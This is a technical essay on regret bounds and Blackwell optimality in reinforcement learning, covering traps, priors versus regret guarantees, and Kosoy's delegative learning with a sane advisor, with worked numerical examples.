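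For an MDP with rational rewards and probabilities, number theory limits how close to one the last crossing between policies' values can be. With ten states, transition probabilities in tenths, and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, Grand-Clément and Petrik's formula guarantees Blackwell optimality at horizons above about 10^553 steps. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to just under 2 trillion steps, mainly by comparing only policies that differ in a single state.

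They also construct an MDP of the same size whose threshold is about a billion steps, so the new bound can't be far too high. In a version with rewards between 0 and 1, a bird sits at the foot of a ladder with nine rungs and earns 0.5 per step. If it tries to climb, it earns nothing for that step. Each rung holds with probability one in ten, and otherwise the bird drops back to the foot. The bird earns 0.5 per step on the lower rungs and 1 per step forever on the top one. An attempt gives up a reward of 0.5 and succeeds one time in a billion, so it is worthwhile only at horizons above about a billion steps.

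The Blackwell-optimal policy is to keep climbing. A bird that follows it with a horizon of a million steps spends about 90% of its time failing at the foot, earns about 0.05 per step, and has a regret of about 0.45. This also affects explicit bounds, because Kosoy proves hers only for discounts above the threshold of every MDP in the class.

Thresholds can be much lower when nothing is random. Allamigeon and colleagues cite a bound by Zwick and Paterson for deterministic problems with n states and whole-number rewards of size at most W. At horizons above 8Wn³ steps, every optimal policy has the best long-run average and so never enters a trap. With ten states and W = 1, that is 8,000 steps. Blackwell optimality also requires choosing correctly among policies with the same average, and the horizon needed for that can grow faster than any power of n even without randomness.

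The threshold is even harder to learn from data. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) describes an MDP in which one policy earns more at the start and 2 per step in the long run, while another earns 2 + θ per step in the long run. The first policy is Blackwell-optimal if θ is zero. For any positive θ the second is, but it overtakes the first only at horizons that grow like 1/θ as θ shrinks. A learner cannot establish from a finite amount of noisy data that θ is exactly zero.

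Boone and Tuynman still construct an algorithm whose probability of guessing wrong tends to zero. It treats policies as tied when their estimated difference is below a threshold that shrinks over time. It can stop and certify its guess to any chosen reliability only if the MDP has a unique Bellman-optimal policy, meaning a single policy whose own average and bias satisfy the optimality equation for average reward. Their result covers MDPs in which the agent can reach every state from every other. An agent that wants low regret doesn't need the certificate, because if it mistakes θ = 10^−9 for zero, it loses at most a billionth of a seed per step.

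### Promises that outlast the evidence

Slow consequences also matter when the true environment lies outside the class. Suppose a bird can peck a left lever, which always drops one seed, or a right lever, which drops none. A lamp flashes messages in Morse code, each at ten times the step number of the previous one. The messages say that if the bird gives up a seed at step t by pecking right, a feeder will drop ten seeds at step 10t. According to them, giving up a seed at step 200 would bring ten at step 2,000.

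Under hypothesis n, the first n−1 messages are false, the nth is true, and no others follow. The prior gives these hypotheses probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. None of them contains a trap, because under each one the promised rewards stop at some fixed step. A bird that always pecks left forgoes a fixed number of seeds under each hypothesis, and the weight of those seeds tends to zero as γ approaches one. The class is therefore learnable, and the Bayes-optimal family learns it.

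In the true environment, which isn't in the class, every message is false. Each broken promise rules out one hypothesis, but the others predicted that failure and keep their relative probabilities. The next message therefore has the same probability of being true as the last one had, one half. The Bayes-optimal bird compares one seed now with ten seeds after another 9t steps at even odds, and pecks right as long as

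5γ^(9t) > 1, which means t < ln 5 / (9 ln(1/γ)) ≈ 0.18/(1−γ).

At a horizon of a million steps, the bird obeys the messages for about 179,000 steps. Those steps carry 16% of the discount weight, so the bird loses 16% of what it could have earned. This share stays the same as γ approaches one, because a longer horizon makes more distant promises attractive. On a scale where 1 is eleven seeds per step, the most any hypothesis allows, the regret is only about 0.015, but it never vanishes. If the messages promised payment at twice the step number instead of ten times, the bird would obey for 1.6 horizons and lose 80% of what it could have earned.

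This bird does the best it can under its prior, unlike the bird that pecked the wrong lever while a lamp alternated, which followed an absurd policy that its class happened to permit. A prior that gave each new message less than a 10% chance of being true would protect this bird, because a less than 10% chance of ten seeds is worth less than one seed now.

It isn't clear whether a prior based on simplicity would protect an agent in this way. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that if every second bit of a sequence is 0, a predictor that weighs computable hypotheses by their simplicity comes to predict those bits with near certainty, even if the other bits encode false warnings of exceptions. But an agent, unlike a predictor, may stand to gain from believing a warning, so a large enough promised reward can lead it to act on an improbable hypothesis.

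### A fixed prior or a regret bound

Kosoy had described the Heaven and Hell pair as a panel with two buttons, where an agent that presses neither within a minute goes to Hell anyway. She asked what assumption could rule out one of the two environments. The critic in the comments would rule out neither, but would give up asymptotic optimality and still have the agent maximise expected utility under a fixed prior. Asymptotic guarantees might suit bounded tasks, the critic argued, but not steering a civilisation, because people can't learn to prevent nuclear war by trial and error. They have to think about it in advance, as they did about deterrence and CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

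The critic's sharpest example concerns posterior sampling. Suppose an agent gives a 5% probability to the hypothesis that a nuclear war would be good, perhaps because it would eliminate other destructive technology for a long time. If the agent samples a hypothesis and acts on it, it has a 5% chance of starting a war each time it samples. After ten independent samples, the chance of war is about 40%. An agent that maximises expected utility weighs the 5% against the 95%, and can decide never to start one.

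Kosoy expected a good algorithm to reject the hypothesis that war is good before acting on it. She sketched a prior that gives extra weight to hypotheses under which the agent's policy has low regret. A peaceful policy does badly if war is good, so that hypothesis would lose weight. The critic called this a hack, because the agent would assume that the world is favourable in general, rather than in the specific ways its knowledge supports. The objection seems right as far as it goes, since the proposal makes a hypothesis less probable because the agent's policy would do badly if it were true, without any evidence against it.

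Kosoy's argument against the fixed prior starts from her view that intelligence should work in most environments, not only on average. An agent that does well only on average can suffer from what she calls "Bayesian paranoia". Suppose a bird gets a reward of 0.8 per step from the left lever. It assigns 88% probability to the right lever giving 0.9 per step, and 12% to Hell if it touches that lever. Trying the right lever has an expected value of 0.88 × 0.9 = 0.792 per step, which is less than 0.8, so the bird never touches it and never learns whether it is harmless. If it is, the bird loses 0.1 per step forever. Had the bird assigned 11% to Hell instead of 12%, it would have tried the lever at once.

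Kosoy suspects that some optimism is part of rationality. The first people to experiment with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions arguably didn't know enough physics to be sure they wouldn't destroy the world, and they had few other ways to make progress. Serious worries about particular experiments came later, once physicists knew enough to name specific dangers. This history is weak evidence for optimism, since nobody would be left to consider it if one of those experiments had ended the world.

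A regret bound doesn't help the paranoid bird either, because its two hypotheses form an unlearnable class for the same reason as Heaven and Hell. A designer who insists on vanishing regret has to exclude one of the bird's hypotheses, and needs outside knowledge to choose which. Choosing between 11% and 12% when fixing a prior requires the same knowledge.

Exact maximisation is also computationally intractable. Kosoy knows of efficient approximations, such as posterior sampling, only for some learnable classes. She suspects that no efficient method exists in general but has no proof. If she is right, the critic's agent may be impossible to build for the decisions that motivated it.

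The critic eventually conceded part of the point. Evolution can select a good prior, but Bayesian theory doesn't explain the further fact that some simple prior does well in this universe.

### One prior, divided in different ways

Kosoy would like to assume that an agent meets dangers in a favourable order, so that what it learns at one stage is enough to avoid the traps at the next. But this is a condition on the whole prior, not on any single environment, and she admits that it may amount to assuming the prior is learnable.

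Whether a prior is learnable depends in turn on how one divides it into hypotheses. Kosoy's example was the fair coin inside the environment, which merges Heaven and Hell into one hypothesis and removes the trap. The Bayesian regret of a policy π shows what changes:

BReg(π, γ) = Σ ζ(μ) · max over π′ of E[U | π′, μ] − Σ ζ(μ) · E[U | π, μ].

The second sum is the policy's expected utility under the whole prior. It is the same however the hypotheses are grouped, so only the first sum, the benchmark, depends on the grouping. Merging hypotheses can lower the benchmark but never raise it, because a single policy must then serve all the merged hypotheses. If all of them are merged into a single environment, the Bayes-optimal policy has zero regret and every prior is learnable.

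Dividing a random environment into separate ones can raise the benchmark. Every policy had an average regret of one half on the coin-driven seed schedules because each schedule counted as a separate environment. Every policy has zero regret if the coin is treated as part of a single random environment.

The critic's proposal has the advantage that nobody has to decide which uncertainty belongs to the agent and which to the world, because an agent that maximises expected utility under a fixed prior acts the same way however its designer divides that prior. A regret guarantee requires that decision, and Kosoy offers no general rule for making it. Where the agent can't safely resolve its uncertainty by testing, she would have it rely on what it has learned from a human advisor.

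## A bound at a fixed discount: delegative reinforcement learning

An agent facing the Heaven and Hell pair can't safely discover by itself which direction is right, but it can watch someone who knows. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy lets the agent delegate single actions to an advisor. She proves a regret bound that holds at a stated γ, includes losses from the first step, and applies even if the environment contains traps.

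### A sane advisor

At each step the agent either takes an ordinary action or delegates. If it delegates, the advisor picks an ordinary action, which affects the environment as if the agent had taken it. The agent then sees the advisor's action and the next state. The environment is a finite MDP, and the agent knows the reward of every state in advance.

The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis pairs a transition rule with an advisor policy, which gives the advisor's probability of taking each action in each state. The advisor's actions are therefore evidence about the environment.

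Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane if, in every state, it never takes an action that is a trap and takes a Blackwell-optimal action with probability above ε. Such an advisor can still be quite incompetent. With two levers that yield 0.9 and 0.5, neither is a trap, so an advisor that pecks at random is ε-sane for any ε below 1/2. A bird that always delegated to this advisor would have a regret of 0.2 at every γ, so the agent has to learn to do better than its advisor.

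With a sane advisor, an agent can learn the Heaven and Hell pair. The advisor has to move left in E and right in F, so an agent that delegates its first move reaches Heaven in both and has no regret. The earlier proof that no agent can learn the pair fails here because delegating is a third option that is good in both environments.

### The algorithm

Kosoy's algorithm is a form of posterior sampling with two settings, an interval length T and a probability threshold η.

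1. At the start of each interval of T steps, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs.
2. At each step, it looks up an action that is Blackwell-optimal under the drawn hypothesis and that the advisor would take with probability above ε if that hypothesis were true.
3. It checks this action against every hypothesis it still holds. If they all give the advisor some chance of taking the action in the present state, the agent takes it. If any of them gives no chance, the agent delegates.
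4. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's action.
5. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below η, and rescales the rest.

If the agent discards the drawn hypothesis partway through an interval, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the check, and delegates when no action does.

While the agent still holds the true hypothesis, it takes only actions that the real advisor might take, and those are never traps. The check also handles the critic's example of posterior sampling, in which one hypothesis in twenty implies that a nuclear war would be good. If war is a trap under the other nineteen, a sane advisor would never start one under any of them, so Kosoy's agent delegates when it samples the twentieth. The advisor then does something other than start a war, and the twentieth hypothesis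 loses weight.

The paranoid bird shows the downside of learning this way. Its left lever gives a reward of 0.8, and its right lever either gives 0.9 or leads to Hell, with the two possibilities equally likely this time. Suppose the advisor pecks right one time in ten if the right lever is harmless, and never if it isn't. When the bird draws the harmless hypothesis, it wants to peck right, but it delegates because the advisor might never do so. If the advisor pecks right even once, the lever must be harmless. Each time the advisor pecks left, the odds that the right lever is harmless fall by a tenth. With η = 0.01, the bird gives up on the right lever after 44 such pecks. If the lever is harmless, there is about a 1% chance that the advisor's first 44 pecks all go left, in which case the bird loses 0.1 per step forever.

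In other environments, an agent that discards the true hypothesis may enter a trap. Kosoy accepts this risk because an agent that never discarded a hypothesis would have to delegate for as long as any hypothesis, however far-fetched, ruled the action out. In a comment on Michael Cohen's 2019 post *Value learning is only asymptotically safe*, she points out that the best η tends to zero as γ approaches one, so the agent becomes more cautious the further ahead it plans.

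### Four sources of regret

Suppose γ is high enough that the Blackwell-optimal actions are the best ones under every hypothesis. Kosoy's theorem then states that the agent's regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, is at most

C · [ ηN + t/T + √((1−γ)T ln N / η) + (1−γ)T ln N (1/ε + |A|) / η² ].

Here |A| is the number of actions, and C is a constant that Kosoy leaves unspecified. As before, t measures how fast a state's value can change with the discount, but it is now averaged over the hypotheses.

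**The ηN term bounds the regret from discarding the true hypothesis.** The agent can discard at most N−1 hypotheses before only one is left. Each time, the chance that it discards the true one is at most η, and regret never exceeds 1.

**The t/T term accounts for the loss from changing plans.** At the end of each interval, the agent may be in a worse state than the best policy would have reached. If it has avoided traps, the resulting loss is at most about 2(1−γ)t per interval. An effective horizon contains 1/((1−γ)T) intervals, so the total loss is at most about 2t/T, which is smaller for longer intervals because the agent changes plans less often.

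**The square-root term bounds the loss from acting on false hypotheses.** With N equally likely hypotheses, the agent starts with ln N units of uncertainty, so it can gain at most ln N units of information in its lifetime. If acting on a drawn hypothesis earns it less than acting on the true one would, the lower-than-expected rewards give it information. Kosoy shows that an interval with an average shortfall of r provides at least 2ηr² units. If every interval in the horizon had that shortfall, the total would be 2ηr²/((1−γ)T). This can't exceed ln N, so r is at most √((1−γ)T ln N / 2η).

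**The last term accounts for the loss from delegating.** The agent delegates only when the hypotheses it still holds, each with probability at least η, disagree about what the advisor might do. The advisor's choice therefore also provides information, at least a constant times ηε, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε). The proof counts each delegation as losing the reward of a whole interval, a share (1−γ)T of the total. It also multiplies by 1/η, because it compares the agent with one that has drawn the true hypothesis, and the probability of that draw may be as low as η. The number of actions appears because the proof needs ε to be below 1/|A|.

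Raising η makes the agent more likely to discard the truth but reduces delegation. Raising T reduces the number of changes of plan but increases the regret from each bad draw and each delegation. Kosoy sets η proportional to (1−γ)^(1/4) and T proportional to (1−γ)^(−1/4). Then (1−γ)T/η is proportional to (1−γ)^(1/2), whose square root is (1−γ)^(1/4), and (1−γ)T/η² is also proportional to (1−γ)^(1/4). All four terms therefore shrink at the same rate.

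No other powers would give a faster rate from this theorem. If ηN and t/T both shrank at least as fast as (1−γ)^x for some x above 1/4, the delegation term would shrink no faster than (1−γ)^(1−3x), which is slower than (1−γ)^(1/4).

With the constants filled in, the corollary states that under every hypothesis

Reg ≤ C·Ξ·(1−γ)^(1/4), where Ξ = (N⁶ ln N (1/ε + |A|)(t+1))^(1/4).

This bound covers each hypothesis separately, so it has an extra factor of N compared with the bound on the average. Its constant C also differs from the one in the theorem.

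### How slowly the world recovers

For the bird that fell ill, t was the average length of the illness, so t = 9 means that a recoverable mistake loses at most about nine steps of full reward. Traps don't raise t, because the value of Hell stays 0 as γ changes.

Kosoy relates t to how quickly the optimal policy settles into its long-run pattern. Suppose the probabilities of being in each state approach that pattern with an error of Fλ^n after n steps, and any repeating cycle is at most P steps long. Then t is at most F(1+λ)/(1−λ) + P. With F = P = 1, the bound is 20 for λ = 0.9 and 200 for λ = 0.99.

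### The bound in numbers

Take ten hypotheses, ε = 0.1, five actions, t = 9 and, for the corollary, C = 1. Then

Ξ = (10⁶ × 2.303 × 15 × 10)^(1/4) ≈ 136.

The bound guarantees a regret of at most 0.1 only when (1−γ)^(1/4) is at most 0.1/136. This requires an effective horizon of about 3.5 × 10¹² steps, or about 110,000 years at one action per second. At horizons below about 350 million steps, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

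At 3.5 × 10¹² steps, Kosoy's formulas give η = 0.001 and T = 1,000. With the theorem's own constant also set to 1, its four terms are as follows.

| Term | What it pays for | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ηN | Discarding the truth | 0.010 |
| t/T | Changing plans | 0.009 |
| √((1−γ)T ln N / η) | Acting on false hypotheses | 0.0008 |
| (1−γ)T ln N (1/ε + \|A\|) / η² | Delegating | 0.010 |

They add up to 0.030 on average, or 0.30 for a single hypothesis after the extra factor of ten. Setting C = 1 in the corollary is therefore generous. Following the numerical factors through Kosoy's proof gives a guarantee of about 0.45 at this horizon. The required horizon grows with the fourth power of the constant, so guaranteeing 0.1 would take about 400 times as many steps.

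The number of hypotheses matters far more than the other quantities. The horizon needed for a given regret is proportional to t+1 and to 1/ε + |A|, but also to N⁶ ln N. Again with C = 1:

| Case | Ξ | Horizon that guarantees regret of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 136 | 3.5 × 10¹² |
| t = 999 instead of 9 | 431 | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| ε = 0.001 instead of 0.1 | 390 | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 100 hypotheses instead of 10 | 5,127 | 6.9 × 10¹⁸ |

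These are upper limits, and the agent may do much better. In Heaven and Hell, the agent delegates once and has no regret. Yet with two hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.9 and t = 1, the corollary guarantees a regret of at most 0.1 only at horizons above about 2.8 million steps.

Kosoy also limits how often the agent asks for help. Under each hypothesis, the probability of more than K delegations is at most

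C · [ Ξ(1−γ)^(1/4) + (1/K) · (N⁶ (ln N)³ (1/ε + |A|)³ / (1−γ))^(1/4) ].

In the example, with C = 1, this bound is 0.1 + 614,000/K, so the chance of more than about 6 million delegations is at most 0.2. Six million steps are less than two millionths of the horizon, and if the horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the 6 million grows only tenfold. The 0.1 remains however large K is, because an agent that has discarded the true hypothesis might keep delegating forever.

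### Conditions on the discount and the hypotheses

The theorem requires γ to exceed every hypothesis's Blackwell threshold, which can be a severe restriction. If one hypothesis contains the ladder with nine rungs, whose threshold corresponds to a horizon of about a billion steps, the theorem doesn't cover an agent with a horizon of a million steps.

The corollary adds a second condition, which keeps T from falling below one step:

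1−γ ≤ (t+1)³ · min(ε, 1/|A|) / (N² ln N).

In the example, this requires a horizon of only about 2.3 steps. The condition never matters if C is at least 1, because the corollary's bound is above 1 anyway wherever the condition fails.

Kosoy states that the algorithm isn't anytime. The agent needs to know γ to set η and T, so each discount has its own policy. Restarting the agent in intervals of doubling length, which works for bandits, doesn't help here. Policies for short horizons use a large η, so the agent may have a real chance of entering a trap in an early interval, and it can't undo that in later ones.

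The numbers of hypotheses, states and actions must also be finite. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes Kosoy's bound as growing linearly with the number of states, but that number doesn't appear in her theorem. Kosoy explains that the agent generalises through its hypotheses, so it doesn't need to see the advisor act in every state, and the bound depends on the number of hypotheses.

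Even a small state space can require a great many hypotheses. With ten states and five actions, there are 10⁵⁰ deterministic transition rules. If each is a hypothesis, the factor N⁶ is 10³⁰⁰. The essay *Entropic Regret I*, from August 2018, contrasts Kosoy's dependence on N with the usual practice in reinforcement learning, which is to cover all transition rules on a given set of states. Its goal is a bound that depends on the entropy of the prior and on a measure of how hard the hypotheses are to tell apart by prediction, but it gives such a bound only for deterministic environments without traps. *Dimensional regret without resets*, from November 2018, also assumes there are no traps and lists a bound of this kind for the delegative setting as a later goal.

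A finite list makes the Bayesian calculation easy, since the agent only has to update N probabilities. But in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider such a list unrealistic for many real-world uses. In later work with Liévano-Karim, they replace the list with a measure of similarity between states. Their agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations and assumes that what the mentor did in one state is nearly as good in a similar one. This allows infinitely many states, but the guarantee only compares the agent with its mentor. If the mentor chooses levers at random, an agent that does no better still satisfies the guarantee, whereas Kosoy's agent has to approach the best policy even when its advisor is poor.

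Besides Kosoy's paper, Plaut and colleagues know of only one earlier paper, by Maillard and colleagues, that uses outside help to bound regret where some states can't be reached from others. Kosoy's result is therefore unusual, even though its numbers are too large to use.

### The 2017 version and Cohen's query

Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, had already proved that regret falls at least as fast as (1−γ)^(1/4). That proof doesn't specify the multiplying constant, which may depend on the hypotheses in any way, so a designer with γ = 0.999999 can't use it to calculate a bound on regret. The 2019 paper shows how the constant depends on N, ε, the number of actions and t, leaving only C unknown.

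A hidden constant doesn't prevent learnability. The 2017 theorem shows that any finite set of environments with sane advisors is learnable, and the theorem on finite subsets extends this to every countable class of them. Each member of the class is now an environment paired with its advisor, so this doesn't contradict the result that Heaven and Hell are unlearnable without help.

The word "merely" in the title refers to *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where only the advisor sees the rewards and the optimal action must be the one the advisor is most likely to take. Regret in that setting falls like (1−γ)^(1/3). The 2017 essay assumes much less about the advisor, but its regret bound falls more slowly.

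It also covers "corrupt" states, in which the advisor and the reward signal are both no longer reliable. The agent treats these states as giving no reward forever. The advisor must never enter one from an uncorrupt state, and there must always be a nearly optimal action that avoids them.

Michael Cohen, one of the designers of the Inq agent, questioned the result in the comments. He suspected that it covered only ergodic MDPs, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. He found no mention of "ergodic" in the essay, but he did find an assumption in an appendix that the agent can reach every state from its starting point. The essay permits discarding unreachable states, and he worried that this might leave only one state.

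The assumption is much weaker than Cohen feared. It removes only states that the agent could never enter, which have no effect on its rewards. The agent can reach both destinations from the start of the Heaven and Hell problem, so both remain, although neither leads to the other. The assumption is used only in the argument about corrupt states. Cohen seems to have accepted this reading later, since Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes Kosoy's 2019 bound as one for a non-ergodic MDP.

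Cohen also rightly questioned the claim that standard regret bounds apply only to learning in episodes. Bounds without episodes exist for environments in which every mistake is recoverable. The 2019 paper corrects the claim, saying that most known bounds either use episodes or assume that there are no traps.

### How safe the advisor has to be

In Kosoy's theorem, the advisor has to recognise traps and avoid all of them in every state, including states that the agent's plans have brought about and that no human has met before. In the 2017 essay, Kosoy called this requirement "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". She added that it makes the theory unsuitable for studying AI that is meant to prevent catastrophes, because it assumes an advisor who can already avoid them.

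Even a very unlikely mistake by the advisor can matter, because the agent checks only whether the advisor's chance of taking an action is zero. Suppose that under all twenty hypotheses the advisor has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a nuclear war by accident. Starting a war then passes the check, so if the agent draws the hypothesis that war is good, it starts one without asking. The theorem assumes that the advisor has no chance of making such a mistake, but any human advisor probably has some.

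In the comments on Cohen's 2019 post, Kosoy refers to a later version that allows the advisor a small probability of losing long-term value. She also suggests limiting how far the agent's behaviour may differ from the advisor's. That would help in the example, since the agent could only rarely take an action that the advisor takes once in a million times.

Kosoy also hopes to go beyond finite MDPs by assuming that the advisor never strays too far from the best course, measured by the time needed to return to it. Another commenter objected that returning is usually impossible in the real world. Kosoy replied that most actions that look reasonable have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption may hold approximately. This is plausible for everyday decisions, but less so for the rare decisions that make traps worth worrying about.

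She also suggests defining a sane advisor by what the advisor believes about the environment. The agent would then do nearly as well as possible by the advisor's own estimate, and the advisor would see no better agent to build. But if the advisor failed to recognise a trap, the agent might not avoid it.

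## How to judge the rate at which regret falls

Kosoy's delegative bound falls like (1−γ)^(1/4), but most theorems in reinforcement learning bound the total regret over T steps, typically at order √T or T^(2/3). Comparing them requires converting total regret into normalised discounted regret.

### From steps to discounts

Suppose one anytime policy has total regret of at most cT^a after T steps, for every T. Since discounted regret is a weighted average of the average regrets over all run lengths, for γ near one it is at most about

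c · Γ(1+a) · (1−γ)^(1−a).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For a between 0 and 1, Γ(1+a) lies between 0.88 and 1, so it has little effect. In a communicating finite MDP, average and discounted regret have slightly different benchmarks, so the conversion adds at most B(1−γ), where B is the bias span.

A bound of c(1−γ)^x guarantees a given regret once the effective horizon reaches (c/regret)^(1/x) steps. With c = 10, this gives:

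| Total regret | Discounted regret | Horizon for regret 0.1 | Horizon for regret 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c√T | c(1−γ)^(1/2) | 10⁴ | 10⁶ |
| cT^(2/3) | c(1−γ)^(1/3) | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| cT^(3/4) | c(1−γ)^(1/4) | 10⁸ | 10¹² |

At one action per second, the horizons for regret 0.1 are about three hours, twelve days and three years. The exponent also determines how much the constant c matters, since doubling c multiplies the required horizon by 4 in the top row and by 16 in the bottom row.

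A bound with a better exponent can still be worse if its constant is larger. For example, 1000(1−γ)^(1/2) is smaller than 10(1−γ)^(1/4) only at horizons above 10⁸ steps. At a million steps, the first bound is 1, which guarantees nothing, and the second is 0.32.

The conversion needs a bound that holds for every T. If a policy is built for a single T, the designer first has to make it anytime, which the doubling trick can do in a bandit.

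### Rates too slow to use

Learnability requires regret to tend to zero, but not as fast as any power of 1−γ. A regret of 1/ln h, where h is the effective horizon, is therefore enough. It reaches 0.1 at about 22,000 steps, sooner than two of the three bounds in the table, but it doesn't reach 0.01 until e^100 steps, or about 3 × 10⁴³.

In some classes, no policy can avoid a rate like this. Suppose the feeder with ten keys first draws the length k of its code, with probability 1/(k(k+1)), and shows k on a sign. Each environment in the class has one fixed code for each length.

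As before, a bird that doesn't know the codes has an average utility of at most h/10^k on k-digit locks, where h is the horizon in steps. It therefore loses almost all the utility it could have had when k is at least log₁₀ h + 2, which happens with probability about 1/(log₁₀ h + 2). At a horizon of a million steps, every policy has a regret of at least about 0.12 for some choice of codes. Reducing the regret to 0.01 takes a horizon of at least about 10⁹⁷ steps.

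This class is still learnable, because the bird can try every code of the length on the sign whenever it has time, and its regret then tends to zero uniformly over the class. If the feeder draws large k more often, the best possible rate is even slower, and it can be arbitrarily slow.

### Lower bounds and uniformity

How good an exponent is depends on the best exponent achievable for the class. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, cites the standard lower bound for ordinary bandits. For any policy and any number of steps N, there is a bandit with n levers and rewards of −1 or 1 in which the policy's total regret is at least √(nN)/10. Scaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 halves this bound.

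In a bandit, normalised regret is at least 1/e times the average regret over one effective horizon. Every policy therefore has regret of at least about √(n(1−γ))/54 in some n-armed bandit, so no family of policies can guarantee an exponent of 1−γ above 1/2 for all bandits at once.

Regret can fall faster in any single bandit. The UCB ("upper confidence bound") algorithm always picks the lever with the highest optimistic estimate, which is its average reward so far plus a margin that shrinks the more the lever is tried. If the best lever beats the next best by Δ, UCB's total regret is at most 16n ln N/Δ + 3n. Normalised regret can therefore fall almost as fast as 1−γ in each bandit separately, but the constant grows without limit as Δ shrinks.

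The same trade-off appears when a bird tests two levers and then commits to one. Its regret depends on how often it tries each lever:

| Tries per lever | Rate for a fixed Δ | Rate for the worst Δ | Bound at h = 10⁶, Δ = 0.2 | Bound at h = 10⁶, worst Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ln h)² | (ln h)²/h | 1/ln h | 0.0001 | 0.031 |
| h^(1/2) | h^(−1/2) | h^(−1/4) | 0.0002 | 0.014 |
| h^(2/3) | h^(−1/3) | h^(−1/3) | 0.002 | 0.010 |

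The shortest test's regret falls at almost the best possible rate in each individual bandit, but its rate over the whole class is useless. If someone reports only that the middle rule's "regret falls like h^(−1/2)", a designer who doesn't know Δ will greatly overestimate the guarantee.

Even the longest of these tests falls short of the uniform exponent of 1/2 that is possible for bandits. UCB achieves that exponent up to a logarithmic factor. With n levers and rewards between −1 and 1, its total regret over N steps is at most 8√(nN ln N) + 3n. But for two levers and a million steps, this bound, rescaled to rewards between 0 and 1, allows an average loss of 0.021 per step, twice as much as the longest test. UCB's bound becomes smaller than the longest test's only after about 240 million steps.

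UCB's regret may be much lower than its upper bound. The lower bound for the same problem is 0.00007 per step, about 300 times smaller. Since the required horizon grows with the square of the constant, the two bounds leave the horizon uncertain by a factor of roughly 90,000. A modified algorithm removes the logarithm from the upper bound, which narrows the gap.

In harder classes, a lower exponent may be the best possible. *Non-Stationary Lipschitz Bandits* (2025) treats infinitely many actions, where similar actions have similar rewards but the rewards can change arbitrarily over time. Its algorithm has regret of order L^(1/3)T^(2/3), where L is the number of significant changes, and no algorithm has a better worst-case rate, up to logarithmic factors. Dividing by T gives an exponent of 1/3, which is optimal for this problem but mediocre for two fixed levers. Kosoy's delegative bound has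 no matching lower bound, so it is unclear whether its exponent of 1/4 is due to the problem or only to the algorithm and its proof.

### The agenda's own bounds

The agenda has produced other regret bounds besides the delegative one. *Dimensional regret without resets* covers MDPs without traps, Kosoy's 2024 thesis covers imprecise bandits, and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* covers more general decisions under worst-case uncertainty. Only the delegative and trap-free bounds use γ.

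| Setting | Stated in | Exponent in γ | Constant depends on | Where the bound starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative learning | γ | 1/4 | hypotheses, actions, advisor, recovery time | above every Blackwell threshold |
| MDPs without traps | γ | 1/2, with a logarithm | bias span and three dimensions | at some unstated γ |
| Imprecise bandits | rounds | 1/2, with logarithms | dimensions and geometry of the class | at the first round |
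| Robust episodic MDPs | episodes | 1/2, with logarithms | states, actions, episode length | at the first episode |

In all four cases, the policy needs γ or the number of rounds as an input. For settings stated in rounds or episodes, the exponent in the table is for a policy made anytime by the doubling trick, with the discount applied to whole rounds or episodes.

**MDPs without traps.** Kosoy's theorem states that, in the limit as γ approaches one, the Bayesian regret of a suitable family is at most

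C · τ · D_loc · √((D_MB + 1) · D_RVO · (1−γ) ln(1/(1−γ))).

C is an unspecified constant, and τ is the largest bias span of any hypothesis. The other quantities measure the size of the class without counting its members:

- D_RVO, a version of what learning theorists call the eluder dimension, is the length of the longest sequence of state–action pairs in which each new pair can still surprise the agent. A pair can do so if two hypotheses nearly agree on all the earlier pairs but disagree on this one.
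- D_MB measures how quickly the number of hypotheses needed to approximate the whole class grows as the approximation gets finer. For a finite class it is zero.
- D_loc is the number of independent directions in which the hypotheses' predictions can vary at a single state–action pair.

Suppose there are ten equally likely hypotheses and τ = 9. Then D_MB is 0, D_loc is at most 10, and D_RVO is at most 45, the number of pairs of hypotheses. Kosoy isn't sure whether a bound proportional to the number of hypotheses would also hold. With C = 1, the formula falls to 0.1 at a horizon of about 750 million steps, or about 9 × 10¹⁰ steps if the bound has to hold for each hypothesis separately. The delegative bound needed 3.5 × 10¹² steps in a similar example.

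The advantage is far greater for large classes. With ten states and five actions, D_RVO is at most 50, D_MB at most 500 and D_loc at most 10, even if the class is a continuum of random transition rules. If no bias span exceeds 9, the formula reaches 0.1 at about 5 × 10¹¹ steps. The delegative bound doesn't apply to a continuum because it requires a finite list of hypotheses.

These horizons are only illustrative, because the theorem doesn't give the γ at which the bound starts to hold. Kosoy notes that the proof also yields a bound at each fixed γ, but the expression is complicated and she doesn't write it out. She also thinks an anytime version is probably possible if the agent varies how long it follows each sampled hypothesis.

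The theorem requires every state to have the same long-run value. This excludes traps in the earlier sense, and also environments where bad luck that no action could have prevented causes a permanent loss. Extending the result to learning with an advisor would therefore also place a stronger requirement on the advisor.

Kosoy chose this approach for its exponent. Her previous entropy-based bound for deterministic environments fell like (1−γ)^(1/2) with episodes but only like (1−γ)^(1/3) without them, and her attempts to include randomness gave even lower exponents. She gave up the dependence on entropy because she considered the dependence on γ more important. If c/regret is 100, raising the exponent from 1/3 to 1/2 shortens the required horizon from 10⁶ to 10⁴ steps.

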